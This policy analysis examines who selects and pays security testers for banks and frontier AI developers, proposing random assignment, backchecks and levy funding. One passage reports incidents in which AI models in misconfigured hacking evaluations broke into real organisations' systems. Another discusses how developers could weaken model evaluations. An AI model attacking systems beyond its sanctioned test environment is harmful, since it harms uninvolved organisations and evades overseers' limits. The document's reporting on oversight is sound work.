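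So client-selected testers do report many problems under a regulator's supervision. In discussing the European rules, FIA (2024), the futures industry's trade body, argued that external testers may find little at mature companies that already run their own tests. The result casts some doubt on this, because the testers found simple ways into companies whose failure could harm the financial system. However, the 469 tactics are successful steps in an attack, not separate weaknesses, and some of the 13 companies may not have been mature in FIA's sense.

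The results look less reliable on the companies' ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers. The companies scored themselves on this, and their scores beat the target in every area. The provider each company had hired was supposed to challenge the scores, and the CBEST guide states that the process "is not self-certification". The high scores may be fair, since knowing about attackers is different from stopping them, but scores that a client proposes and its own contractor reviews could be too lenient.

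The client hires the testers in every CBEST assessment, so the yearly results cannot show whether assigned testers would have found more. The results also do not show how much the testers missed. It is unclear whether any regulator has compared assigned testers with client-selected ones, and neither the CBEST guide nor the EU's detailed rules provide for such a comparison.

British regulators are already entitled to see the draft and final reports of every CBEST assessment. They could compare the two, count how often severity ratings fell between them, and check whether this happened more with some testing firms than others. For a sample of the changes, they could visit the bank and examine the technical evidence missing from their copies.

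Regulators could also assign testers at random to half of the banks. The earlier design for an experiment with planted flaws needed about 72 tests, which would take more than five years at 13 a year. A trial on real systems would probably need more, because nobody knows how many flaws each system contains. A joint trial with European authorities would be faster.

### The case for assignment and what it costs

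Assignment gives testers less incentive to soften a report, deliberately or unconsciously. In Gujarat, false reports fell sharply under a system that combined assignment with better pay and backchecks. Assignment also keeps firms known for thoroughness from losing work to more lenient ones.

One drawback is that the regulator may pick an unsuitable tester. A team that excels at attacking websites may know little about the old mainframes that process a bank's payments. The ECB's procurement guidance notes that fake emails have to be in the language of the bank's staff and that a test can disrupt live systems. A client knows its technology and may be better at judging who can attack it safely.

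Assignment also makes it less clear who should pay for an accident. Under DORA, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), financial companies remain "fully responsible" for the impact of their tests. This is reasonable when a bank has chosen the testers. If a tester chosen by the regulator brought down the bank's payment system, the bank would have good reason to object to paying for the damage. A scheme with assigned testers would need insurance or a public fund for such accidents, and a rule that lets the bank stop an attack that has become dangerous. CBEST and the EU rules already let the bank suspend a test in such cases.

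A shortage of testers makes it harder to match companies with suitable ones. The EU rules allow for exceptional cases in which a company can't find testers who meet all the requirements, so regulators evidently expect occasional shortages. Assigning testers doesn't increase their number, but a regulator could spread the tests over the year and book firms in advance. AI may also help. Pogorelec reports that 65% of the threat-led testing providers in CREST's survey expect AI to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year.

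Clients may also cooperate less with testers they did not choose. A threat-led test depends on the client's help, because testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a login that lets them continue the attack. A resentful bank could take two weeks to provide one. Engineers may hide what they know if they think the tester is spying for the regulator. The rules can deal with open obstruction by setting deadlines and having testers record every request and how long the client took to answer. They can do less about an engineer who doesn't mention a neglected server.

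The EU rules strongly encourage authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same company while the test is under way. A bank's staff may speak more openly if they know that the person managing the test isn't also inspecting them. But the supervisors eventually see the results, so this separation won't reassure everyone.

The risk of leaks grows with the number of people who hold the reports. A regulator that assigned testers and kept their full reports would have a list of ways into every large bank in the country that would attract foreign intelligence services. This is a good reason to remove technical details from the regulator's copy. India's stock exchange requires brokers to store the auditor's evidence securely and allows officials to examine it during an inspection. A regulator could assign the tester and check the evidence in the same way, without keeping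 a copy.

Regulators can also have reasons to avoid bad news. A supervisor that has called a bank sound for years will look careless if testers take over the bank's payment system in a week. The Bank of England says CBEST supports "global competitiveness" as well as financial stability, and a regulator that wants its country's banks to look attractive may not welcome a series of bad reports. A regulator may also feel unable to refuse approval, as FedRAMP felt with Microsoft. A regulator in any of these positions might assign a tester it expects to be gentle, or quietly drop one that causes trouble.

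A random draw would prevent the first of these if the regulator could not repeat the draw until it liked the result. An independent body could prevent the second by deciding which firms stay on the list and publishing its reasons for removing one. Neither measure makes a regulator act on a bad report. For that, someone else has to see the report, such as a second authority or an auditor who answers to parliament.

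### Shortlists, vetoes and central payment

A regulator can give the client some say without letting it choose the tester freely. Suppose 12 testing firms have the skills to test a bank, three of them are lenient, and the bank knows which three and wants one of them. The table shows the bank's chance of getting one under different rules.

| Rule | Chance of a lenient tester |
|---|---:|
| The bank chooses from all 12 firms | 100% |
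| The regulator draws three firms at random and the bank chooses one | 62% |
| The regulator draws three, the bank rejects one, and a draw decides between the other two | 37% |
| The regulator draws one firm at random | 25% |

All of these rules work only if the regulator draws up the shortlist. If the bank could submit its own list of three for a random draw, it would name three lenient firms, and the draw would still select a lenient one.

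Letting the bank reject one of three firms raises the chance of a lenient tester by only 12 percentage points, but it could leave a testing firm known to be especially strict with no work. This would happen if every bank rejected that firm whenever its name came up, and other firms would then learn not to be as strict.

A bank that rejects the tester chosen by the regulator should have to give a reason the regulator can check, such as a conflict of interest, a missing skill or poor handling of data on an earlier job. This would reverse the EU arrangement, in which the bank chooses and the authority can refuse on stated grounds. The bank could still reject an incompetent tester, but could not reject one for being too thorough.

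Central payment would fit well with this. Each company would pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator would use it to pay the testers at rates based on the size and complexity of the systems. The fund should also pay for backchecks, because a guaranteed fee does not make a tester work hard. It could also cover a few days of preparation, so that an assigned team can learn an unfamiliar company's systems before the attack begins.

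## Who tests the security of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers usually tell the public only that they have hired penetration testers, without naming them. By contrast, a bank that undergoes a CBEST test must show its regulator whom it has hired.

"Security testing" can mean two different jobs. Some firms attack a developer's own networks to find out whether an intruder could steal the model weights or customers' data. Others evaluate the models, for instance by measuring how well a model can hack, and their results don't show whether a thief could copy the weights. OpenAI (2026) calls the Israeli firm Irregular one of its "external cybersecurity testing partners", but the work it describes was measuring the hacking skills of OpenAI's models, not attacking the company's own networks. ITPro, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations "to test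 systems", which could mean either job.

### What five developers disclose

OpenAI says on its security page that it has a SOC 2 report and that an independent auditor has evaluated the systems behind its business products. In what appears to be an older copy of the page, OpenAI also says these products undergo "regular third-party penetration testing". An August 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also mentions regular red-team assessments of its infrastructure by independent third parties. OpenAI doesn't name any of these firms there. Customers can ask for compliance documents through OpenAI's *Trust Portal*.

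Salesforce's website has evidence of an actual test. The *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* there is labelled "OpenAI" and covers 11 to 15 December 2023. It deliberately omits the findings, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Salesforce commissioned the test.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is similarly brief. In a record of its voluntary commitments, it says it hires independent assessors to evaluate its security controls and posts the resulting certificates and attestations on its Trust Center. On a support page, it lists SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate, copies of which are available on request.

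Anthropic and OpenAI are more open about who evaluates their models. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR, a non-profit research group. OpenAI also says it continues to work with the two government bodies.

Less is known about the other three. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. It describes Meta's and xAI's use of outside assessors as more variable.

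In the table, "undisclosed" means the company mentions outside testers but withholds the detail. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the company has published anything on the point.

| Developer | Outside testers of its own systems | Who chose and paid them, and whether they return | Report or summary | Named evaluators of its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unnamed red teams (August 2025), penetration testers and auditor (undated) | Tests are "regular"; the rest undisclosed | SOC 2 report, through a customer portal (undated) | UK AISI and CAISI (2025), Irregular (August 2026) |
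| Anthropic | Unnamed assessors (undated) | Anthropic engages them; payment and return undisclosed | SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, on request (undated) | UK AISI, CAISI and METR (undated), Irregular (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established | None as of January 2026; Irregular confirmed its own role in September 2026 |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Irregular (August 2026) |
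| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

A developer may have a good reason not to name the firms that test its network. Their files describe ways into the developer's systems, so an attacker who knew a firm's name might steal the files instead of attacking the developer directly. But the developer could still disclose how it chooses its testers, how it pays them and how often it changes them.

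The documents available to customers also contain little about the security of model weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration tests, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are mature and widely used, while outside assessment of how well a developer protects its weights is far less developed. A developer can therefore hold all the usual certificates even if no outsider has examined the defences that matter most to the public.

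### Access as a form of payment

Developers and model evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case, according to Brundage and colleagues. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access or the right to publish. An outsider who reads a favourable evaluation can't tell whether the evaluator would have been free to publish an unfavourable one.

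Philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most of this work. Even an evaluator funded by grants needs access to a developer's next model. Without it, the evaluator has less to publish and may struggle to attract donors and staff. Access is therefore part of V, the value of the client's future work in the earlier inequality, so V is above zero even when the developer pays the evaluator nothing. Paying evaluators from another source would not remove the developer's influence over them.

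A developer can also limit a critic's testing without refusing access. Evaluators often get only days or weeks with a model before its release, so a developer could give a critic access a week late and blame a busy launch, and nobody could prove the delay was deliberate.

Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that endanger their access and may soften critical conclusions. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models, so they have reason to know how assessors and developers negotiate. They also have an interest in the paper's main proposal, a larger auditing industry with stronger safeguards. The paper is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it gives no example of a softened conclusion and can't show how often assessors give in.

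Network testers probably feel this pressure less, because a conventional penetration testing firm can work for banks and retailers if a developer drops it. But a firm that wants to specialise in protecting model weights can learn the work at only a few companies, so it would be reluctant to fall out with any of them.

Some developers have begun to publish part of their terms. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The agreement gives METR wide access to records and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic still chose its own investigator, and METR will want access to future Claude models. But because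 these terms are public, outsiders can at least compare the promised access with whatever METR later reports.

### One evaluator for four developers

The incidents that METR is investigating all happened in tests built by one supplier, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). The company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to Robinson (2026), and its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It sets hacking exercises for new models in simulated networks. In 2026 a configuration error left some of these exercises connected to the internet, and models from four developers got into the systems of real organisations.

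| Developer | When the incidents happened | When it learned of them | When the public learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three from April onwards, one in January | 24 July; August for the January incident | 30 July and September, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August, after a press report |
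| Google | May | July | 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked |

Anthropic, a client of Irregular, found the problem first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Anthropic started the search because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment and did not involve Irregular.

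Google took much longer to go public. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Google knew about the incidents in July but thought they did not warrant disclosure, because its model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company (quoted in Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*). Irregular said it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

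In early August, a reporter asked Irregular whether other clients had the same problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not give further details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in which it accepted that a human oversight had led it to give a fictional target the name of a real website. The firm said it had fixed the problem and made sure the affected parties were notified, and that it would publish a paper on safer testing. It also said it had waited to publish the post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly.

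Google had not yet commented. Unless Irregular meant something narrow by "relevant", the statement was wrong, and it would have led readers to think they already knew every developer involved. A contract may have barred Irregular from naming Google, but Irregular could still have avoided implying that the list was complete.

Security experts also criticised the post for giving no total number of incidents and no dates for the promised improvements. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that nothing in the post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The same article contrasts the post with a report from UK AISI, a government institute that had separate incidents of its own that summer. AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave times and promised an independent review.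 It had no fee-paying client to protect, although one comparison can't show that this was why it disclosed more.

Irregular made a mistake in setting up tests, which a thorough, independent evaluator could also have made. None of this proves that its evaluations were biased, and there is no evidence that it made any model look safer to please a developer. Anthropic also took part of the blame, since it could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully.

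The episode is better evidence of how much depends on one small firm. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that this concentration is a greater risk than the misconfiguration. The article wrongly counts the Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's incidents, but its argument doesn't depend on that error. If a shared evaluator is too lenient, all of its clients' models look safer than they are, and comparing developers won't reveal the problem. However, sharing an evaluator does make different developers' results easier to compare.

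Irregular seems to have lost little business. In an interview for Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026), its co-founder Omer Nevo said that the firm had deepened its work with the leading developers. Globes reported that investors were negotiating a valuation more than three times the previous year's. Nevo had an interest in sounding confident, and the funding round was not complete. Still, smart contract auditors lost market share for a while after a breach, and there is no visible sign that Irregular did. The developers may have forgiven an honest mistake for which they were partly responsible, or they may have had no other suitable firm to hire. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the head of a rival firm, Gray Swan, who was sympathetic and suggested that the whole field needed new practices.

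Irregular is also working more closely with developers. Nevo told Globes that the firm now helps train models to be safer, and a Google executive quoted by Sabin called it "our training partner". A firm that helps train a model and then evaluates it is partly evaluating its own work. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where it earned about $27 million from consulting and $25 million from auditing, according to figures Brundage and colleagues cite. Irregular could reduce the conflict by declining to evaluate models it has helped train, or by telling readers when it has done both.

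### Testers who need the developer's models

Testing firms are also starting to rely on developers as suppliers. On 8 October 2026 TrustedSec, an American penetration testing firm, announced that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network. It plans to use OpenAI's models in penetration tests, red-team exercises and defensive work, subject to approval and only with each client's permission. TrustedSec doesn't say it tests OpenAI, so the announcement is not evidence of a current conflict of interest.

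The firm would have a conflict of interest if it were hired to attack OpenAI's own networks. Suppose OpenAI paid £200,000 for the test, while its models saved the firm £1 million a year on work for other clients. Losing access to the models would then cost the firm five times as much in a year as losing the fee. This could influence the testers even if OpenAI made no threats, because they might worry that a harsh report would affect their access to the next version.

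Having a regulator assign the tester would not solve this, because a firm that no longer needs the client to rehire it may still need the client's software for all its other jobs. The regulator would have to ask about the firm's suppliers as well as its past and future contracts, and might also need to ask whether any supplier competes with the client. For example, a firm that used OpenAI's models to test Anthropic would pass details of Anthropic's defences through a rival's product, though Anthropic could refuse permission.

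The power this gives a developer depends on how easily testers can switch to another model. The Next Web reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model running on its own machines, because commercial American models refused to process records containing live attack code. Special access is valuable because ordinary access was not enough for that work. But Hugging Face had a substitute, and a testing firm that keeps one ready has less to fear from its main supplier.

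In August TrustedSec's chief technology officer, Justin Elze, criticised Irregular, an OpenAI contractor, telling The Record that its monitoring trouble seemed "like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services". Elze may be just as blunt now, but outsiders have a new reason to wonder whether any favourable comment from TrustedSec about OpenAI is candid.

### Stronger and weaker pressures than in other markets

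A testing firm with few clients depends more on each one. Suppose a firm's clients are all worth the same and would all leave if it were caught softening a report. With the earlier figures (a discount factor of 0.9 and a 0.3 difference in the chance of being rehired), softening a report gains the firm 0.27 times the value of one client, while exposure costs it the value of every client. Softening therefore pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.27 divided by the number of clients. That threshold is 0.09% for a firm with 300 clients and 6.75% for a firm with four.

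This overstates the problem for a network tester whose other clients are banks and retailers. It may understate the problem for a specialist evaluator, because the calculation assumes that the evaluator's other clients would leave if they learned it had gone easy on a rival. Some might instead stay in the hope of getting the same leniency.

Few firms are qualified to test the security of frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while Globes puts Irregular's staff at 50. There are many more conventional penetration testers, but few of them may be able to test a developer against its most capable attackers, because imitating a foreign intelligence service is harder and more expensive than imitating an ordinary criminal.

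A shortage of assessors can protect a strict one, as it did at Chile's monopoly car inspection stations. A developer with only two suitable testers to choose from would also find it hard to switch to a more lenient one. But the shortage makes testers more independent only if the developer has to hire one. Chilean drivers had to get an inspection, whereas a developer that uses outside evaluators voluntarily can do without one or rely on its own staff.

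Secrecy is probably the biggest difference between this market and those where reputation has some effect on testers. When thieves rob a smart contract, anyone can look up who audited it. If someone copied a developer's weights, the public might never hear of the theft, let alone see the results of the last penetration test. Because the testing contract is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether a tester is staying silent because of a confidentiality clause or to please the client. At Microsoft's GCC High, a government reviewer was at least pressing for the missing diagrams.

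The theft of its weights would hurt the developer itself, however, so its security team has good reason to hire strict network testers. In contrast, other people breathed most of the smoke from a textile plant in Gujarat, and a driver loses little if a garage passes a polluting car. The Gujarat experiment is therefore probably a poor guide to how much assigning testers would improve these private reports.

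That interest falls short of the public's in two ways. The developer would not bear all the harm a thief could do with its weights, so protection that makes commercial sense for the company may be too weak for everyone else. The developer can also learn the truth about its security from a strict private report and still show outsiders only a certificate, a summary without findings, or nothing.

The developer's self-interest protects the public even less when the outside firm is evaluating a model. If an evaluator finds that a new model could help criminals break into hospitals, delaying the launch would cost the developer money, while most of the harm from the break-ins would fall on the hospitals. So the same company could sensibly want the harshest network tester it can find and a more lenient model evaluator.

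## Laws and proposals on who should choose and pay AI security testers

Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks on frontier AI developers, but nearly all of the new rules let the developer choose and pay the checker. Most of these rules cover how developers manage dangerous models and address network security only briefly.

### What the laws say

The strictest rule is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire a third party for an independent audit every year from January 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a note to clients titled *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls it the first American law to require such audits.

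Under the Act, the developer picks the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result, such as by offering a bonus for a clean report. The report must disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. But an auditor that disappoints the developer can still lose next year's contract, and the Act sets no limit on how long a developer may keep the same auditor.

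The audit also involves much less than a penetration test. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on its "frontier AI framework", a published document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. If the developer commits in its framework to a yearly penetration test by outsiders, the auditor should check that the test took place, but a developer that makes no such commitment can pass the audit without one.

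Some promises are also easy to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer offers outside stress tests of its safeguards only if it decides that a release warrants them and good testers are available. An auditor could truthfully report that this developer had kept this promise even if it had never ordered a test.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the findings about security are the most likely to be removed. The Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to hold some,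 but it gives officials no clear right to demand one.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their cybersecurity practices and to disclose whether outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced a 2025 version. It requires a similar framework, including how the developer uses third parties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could probably comply with both laws without using outside network testers. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification,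 California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

Developers of general-purpose AI can sign a European Union code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Developers look for these assessors themselves. The evaluations assess models, so a developer could meet this requirement without letting anyone attack its networks. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

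The European Commission has a power that comes closer to assigning testers. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or, under Article 92 of the AI Act, appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer has no say in who does the evaluation. But this power is for particular cases, such as when a developer's documents leave it unclear whether it has complied, rather than for regular testing. It also doesn't clearly allow experts to attack a developer's networks.

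| Rule | Does it require an outside assessor? | Who selects and pays | Does it require a penetration test? | Rotation or assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | No, only an audit of compliance, including with the developer's own framework | Neither |
| California SB 53 | No | Developer, if it uses one | No | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Developer, if it uses one | No | Neither |
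| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories that can find one | Developer | Not as part of the external evaluations | Neither |
| Commission's power under the EU AI Act | Only when the Commission decides to evaluate | Commission selects | Not clearly | Assignment, case by case |

Outside checks are even less common elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it examined provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party; some offered both. The independent checks came mostly from financial supervision and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's guidance requires qualified external parties to carry out a yearly cybersecurity review of the AI companies that supply licensed financial institutions. A country with no frontier developer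 of its own could use this approach to demand evidence about a foreign developer's security, because the banks that buy the developer's models need permission to operate.

### Licensing the verifiers

Several American lawmakers want governments to license the firms, often called independent verification organisations, that check AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the laws and bills so far. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, under which a state agency will approve verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Companies do not have to use one. Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case in civil lawsuits.

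Two federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also provides for audits twice a year, by verifiers licensed by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both focus on catastrophic risks from models.

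Licensing limits the developer to approved firms, as CBEST does for British banks, but doesn't determine who chooses among them. Some of the proposed terms could make leniency more profitable. The help Connecticut offers in court makes a favourable report more valuable to the company, so a lenient verifier can expect more business. The Great American AI Act draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This lowers L, the loss from exposure in the earlier inequality, for a firm that is careless or unknowingly biased.

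Brundage and colleagues support giving auditors some protection from liability, because auditors are typically far smaller than developers and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. They would protect only auditors that follow established good practice, and would avoid situations where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

### Rules for auditors whom developers pay

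Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposals for limiting a developer's influence over its auditors. They say payment should never depend on the audit's result. Auditors should disclose their financial ties to the developer, and people who move between the two should go through a cooling-off period. Lead auditors should not own shares in the company they audit. Standard contracts would guarantee a minimum of access and independence, so that a developer couldn't look for the auditor willing to accept the weakest terms.

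They also propose that audit firms avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm whose clients are all the same size would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. With the earlier figures, a firm with four equal clients gains from softening whenever the chance of exposure is below 6.75%. That threshold falls to about 3.9% with seven clients and 2.7% with ten.

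Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit on the share of fees a testing firm can earn from one client, because there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. Conventional penetration testers could meet the usual limit more easily because they also work for banks and retailers. But a limit on fees wouldn't count the value of access to a developer's models, which doesn't appear as income in a testing firm's accounts.

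Cooling-off periods can also exclude people an audit needs, because there are so few experts. Someone who left a developer last month may be one of the few people who understand how it stores its weights. Brundage and colleagues would let such a person advise on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, while someone else leads the audit. This is a sensible compromise if the audit report names the person and the question. Otherwise, the lead auditor could sign work that the former employee had done.

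Many of these ideas also appear in AEF-1, the first published standard for outside evaluations of frontier AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025. AEF-1 prohibits pay that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues cite its guidance that people should recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the developer.

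AEF-1 also covers the conditions of the work, which Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* as enough model access, computing power and time, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. At a minimum, evaluators must be able to ask the model any questions they like. These conditions would prevent a developer from sabotaging an evaluation by handing over the model two days before release.

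AEF-1 applies once a developer has given an evaluator access. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can get adequate access on its own terms in the first place, and keep it. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes, and found that groups which designed an evaluation but didn't control the computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent. The sample is small and mostly covers groups with few resources, but well-funded evaluators also depend on developers for access.

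AEF-1 is also a voluntary standard for evaluating models. A version for network tests would have to cover different things, such as whether the testers may trick employees, whether the weights are in scope, and who can stop the attack.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues say the industry should make progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't leave them financially dependent on developers. They list payment by insurers, pools of money run by a regulator, levies on the industry, and fees from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any particular option, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

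Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have an interest in accuracy, but only about losses they might have to pay. Suppose a stolen model could cause $1 billion of damage and the developer's policy pays at most $100 million. A security measure that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point would save society $10 million on average but the insurer only $1 million. If the measure cost $5 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it or to pay for a test that showed the need for it.

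The developer also chooses its insurer, so if one insurer sends strict testers and raises the premium after a bad report, the developer can switch to a more lenient one. An insurer may also prefer a harsh report, which can justify a higher premium or a refusal to pay a claim. Insurance would work better if the law required developers to carry a large amount of it and a regulator chose the testers whom insurers paid. According to Brundage and colleagues, insurers are still seeking permission from regulators to exclude some AI risks from their policies.

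Business customers want accurate reports too, but each would rather let the others pay. If a bank paid for a test of its AI supplier and its competitors could read the result, they would benefit without paying.

A common fund avoids this problem if every developer has to contribute. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version, in which frontier companies pool money for assessments and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, gets the fund started. This version could begin quickly because it needs no new law. But companies could stop paying, so the assessors would still have reason not to offend them.

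Funding oversight through an irrevocable trust reduces this pressure but does not remove it. Meta, for instance, put $130 million into such a trust to pay for six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the trust needs topping up, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the board depends entirely on Meta to do it.

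Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy. An administrator that neither developers nor verifiers control would collect the money, assign verifiers and pay them as they complete each stage. Verifiers would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Developers could object to a verifier only because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would gain from compulsory funding. Their plan is for evaluations of AI systems in use, so it would need some changes before it could cover penetration tests of the networks that hold model weights.

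### A design for one developer

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a well-funded criminal group could steal an AI developer's model weights. It has approved eight testing firms with the necessary skills. One sells the developer security products, two couldn't do their other work without the developer's AI models, and one has no staff free this year. The other four pass security checks and go on the shortlist.

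An independent administrator draws one of the four firms at random. The developer may object to the draw only for a reason the administrator can verify. The firm sends four testers for 20 weeks, including preparation and reporting.

The regulator sets the goal, and the developer helps plan a safe way to reach it. The testers try to copy a harmless marker file that the developer has stored beside the weights, under the same protection. If they get the marker, they could have taken the weights, but no outsider holds a copy of the model. The testers start with no access. If they are still outside after six weeks, the developer gives them an ordinary employee's login, and the report records that they needed it.

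The testers send their draft to the regulator and the developer on the same day. The developer can dispute any finding in writing, and the testers reply in writing. Brundage and colleagues likewise want the final record to include a company's objections where appropriate, so readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. If the developer refuses to hand over evidence, the testers write that they could not assess that part of the system. Kalkar and colleagues would treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid result so a company can't pass by withholding information, as Microsoft arguably did with its encryption diagrams.

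The administrator then draws a second firm from the other three for a backcheck, which takes two of its testers ten weeks. They attack one part of the network without seeing the first team's findings, then read the full report and the first team's logs and check whether any severity ratings are too low. If they find a serious flaw that the report left out, they may be able to tell from the logs whether the first team had found it too. The first firm isn't penalized for a single honest miss, but it loses its place on the approved list if it conceals a flaw or repeatedly misses things.

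All large developers pay into a fund, which pays the first firm's fee. The backcheck is mainly meant to stop that firm from doing less work than the fund paid for.

### What could go wrong

The shortage of experts is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The test and backcheck together take 100 weeks of one tester's time for each developer. Five developers would need 500 tester-weeks a year, or about 13 testers if each could work for 40 weeks. It should be possible to find that many people with the right skills, though it will be harder if they must have no ties to any developer.

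Those ties are social as well as financial. Kalkar and colleagues quote research by Bogen and others that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. Choosing evaluators at random can't remove the bias that comes from liking the developer's engineers if everyone in the pool knows them. Conventional penetration testers may be less prone to this bias, because many of them come from outside this circle.

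A small pool also weakens the backcheck. If the same four firms stay on the shortlist, a firm that exposes another's mistakes has a one-in-three chance of having that firm check its next test, so all four would have reason to go easy on each other. A government team, or a firm from another country that never carries out the main tests, could do the backchecks instead. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in yearly funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, although evaluating models is different from attacking networks.

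The risk to secrecy is a more serious objection. Each test gives at least six outsiders detailed knowledge of how to break into one of the most valuable targets in the world, and a new draw every year would soon raise the number to dozens. Assigning a firm for two years at a time would slow that increase. The report also need not leave the developer's building. Illinois already lets developers restrict what auditors copy or take away and require them to work on site. The regulator's staff could read the full report there and keep only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change to it. They would need to be free to return at any time, or the developer could use the arrangement to keep them away from awkward findings.

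The cost is small for large developers. At $10,000 per tester per week, the main test would cost $800,000 and the backcheck $200,000. Administration, insurance and secure rooms would add another $200,000, bringing the total to $1.2 million. That is 0.24% of $500 million, the revenue above which Illinois counts a developer as large. The total doesn't include the engineers' time or any delay to other security work. A start-up might not be able to afford such a test, which is a good reason to limit the duty to large developers.

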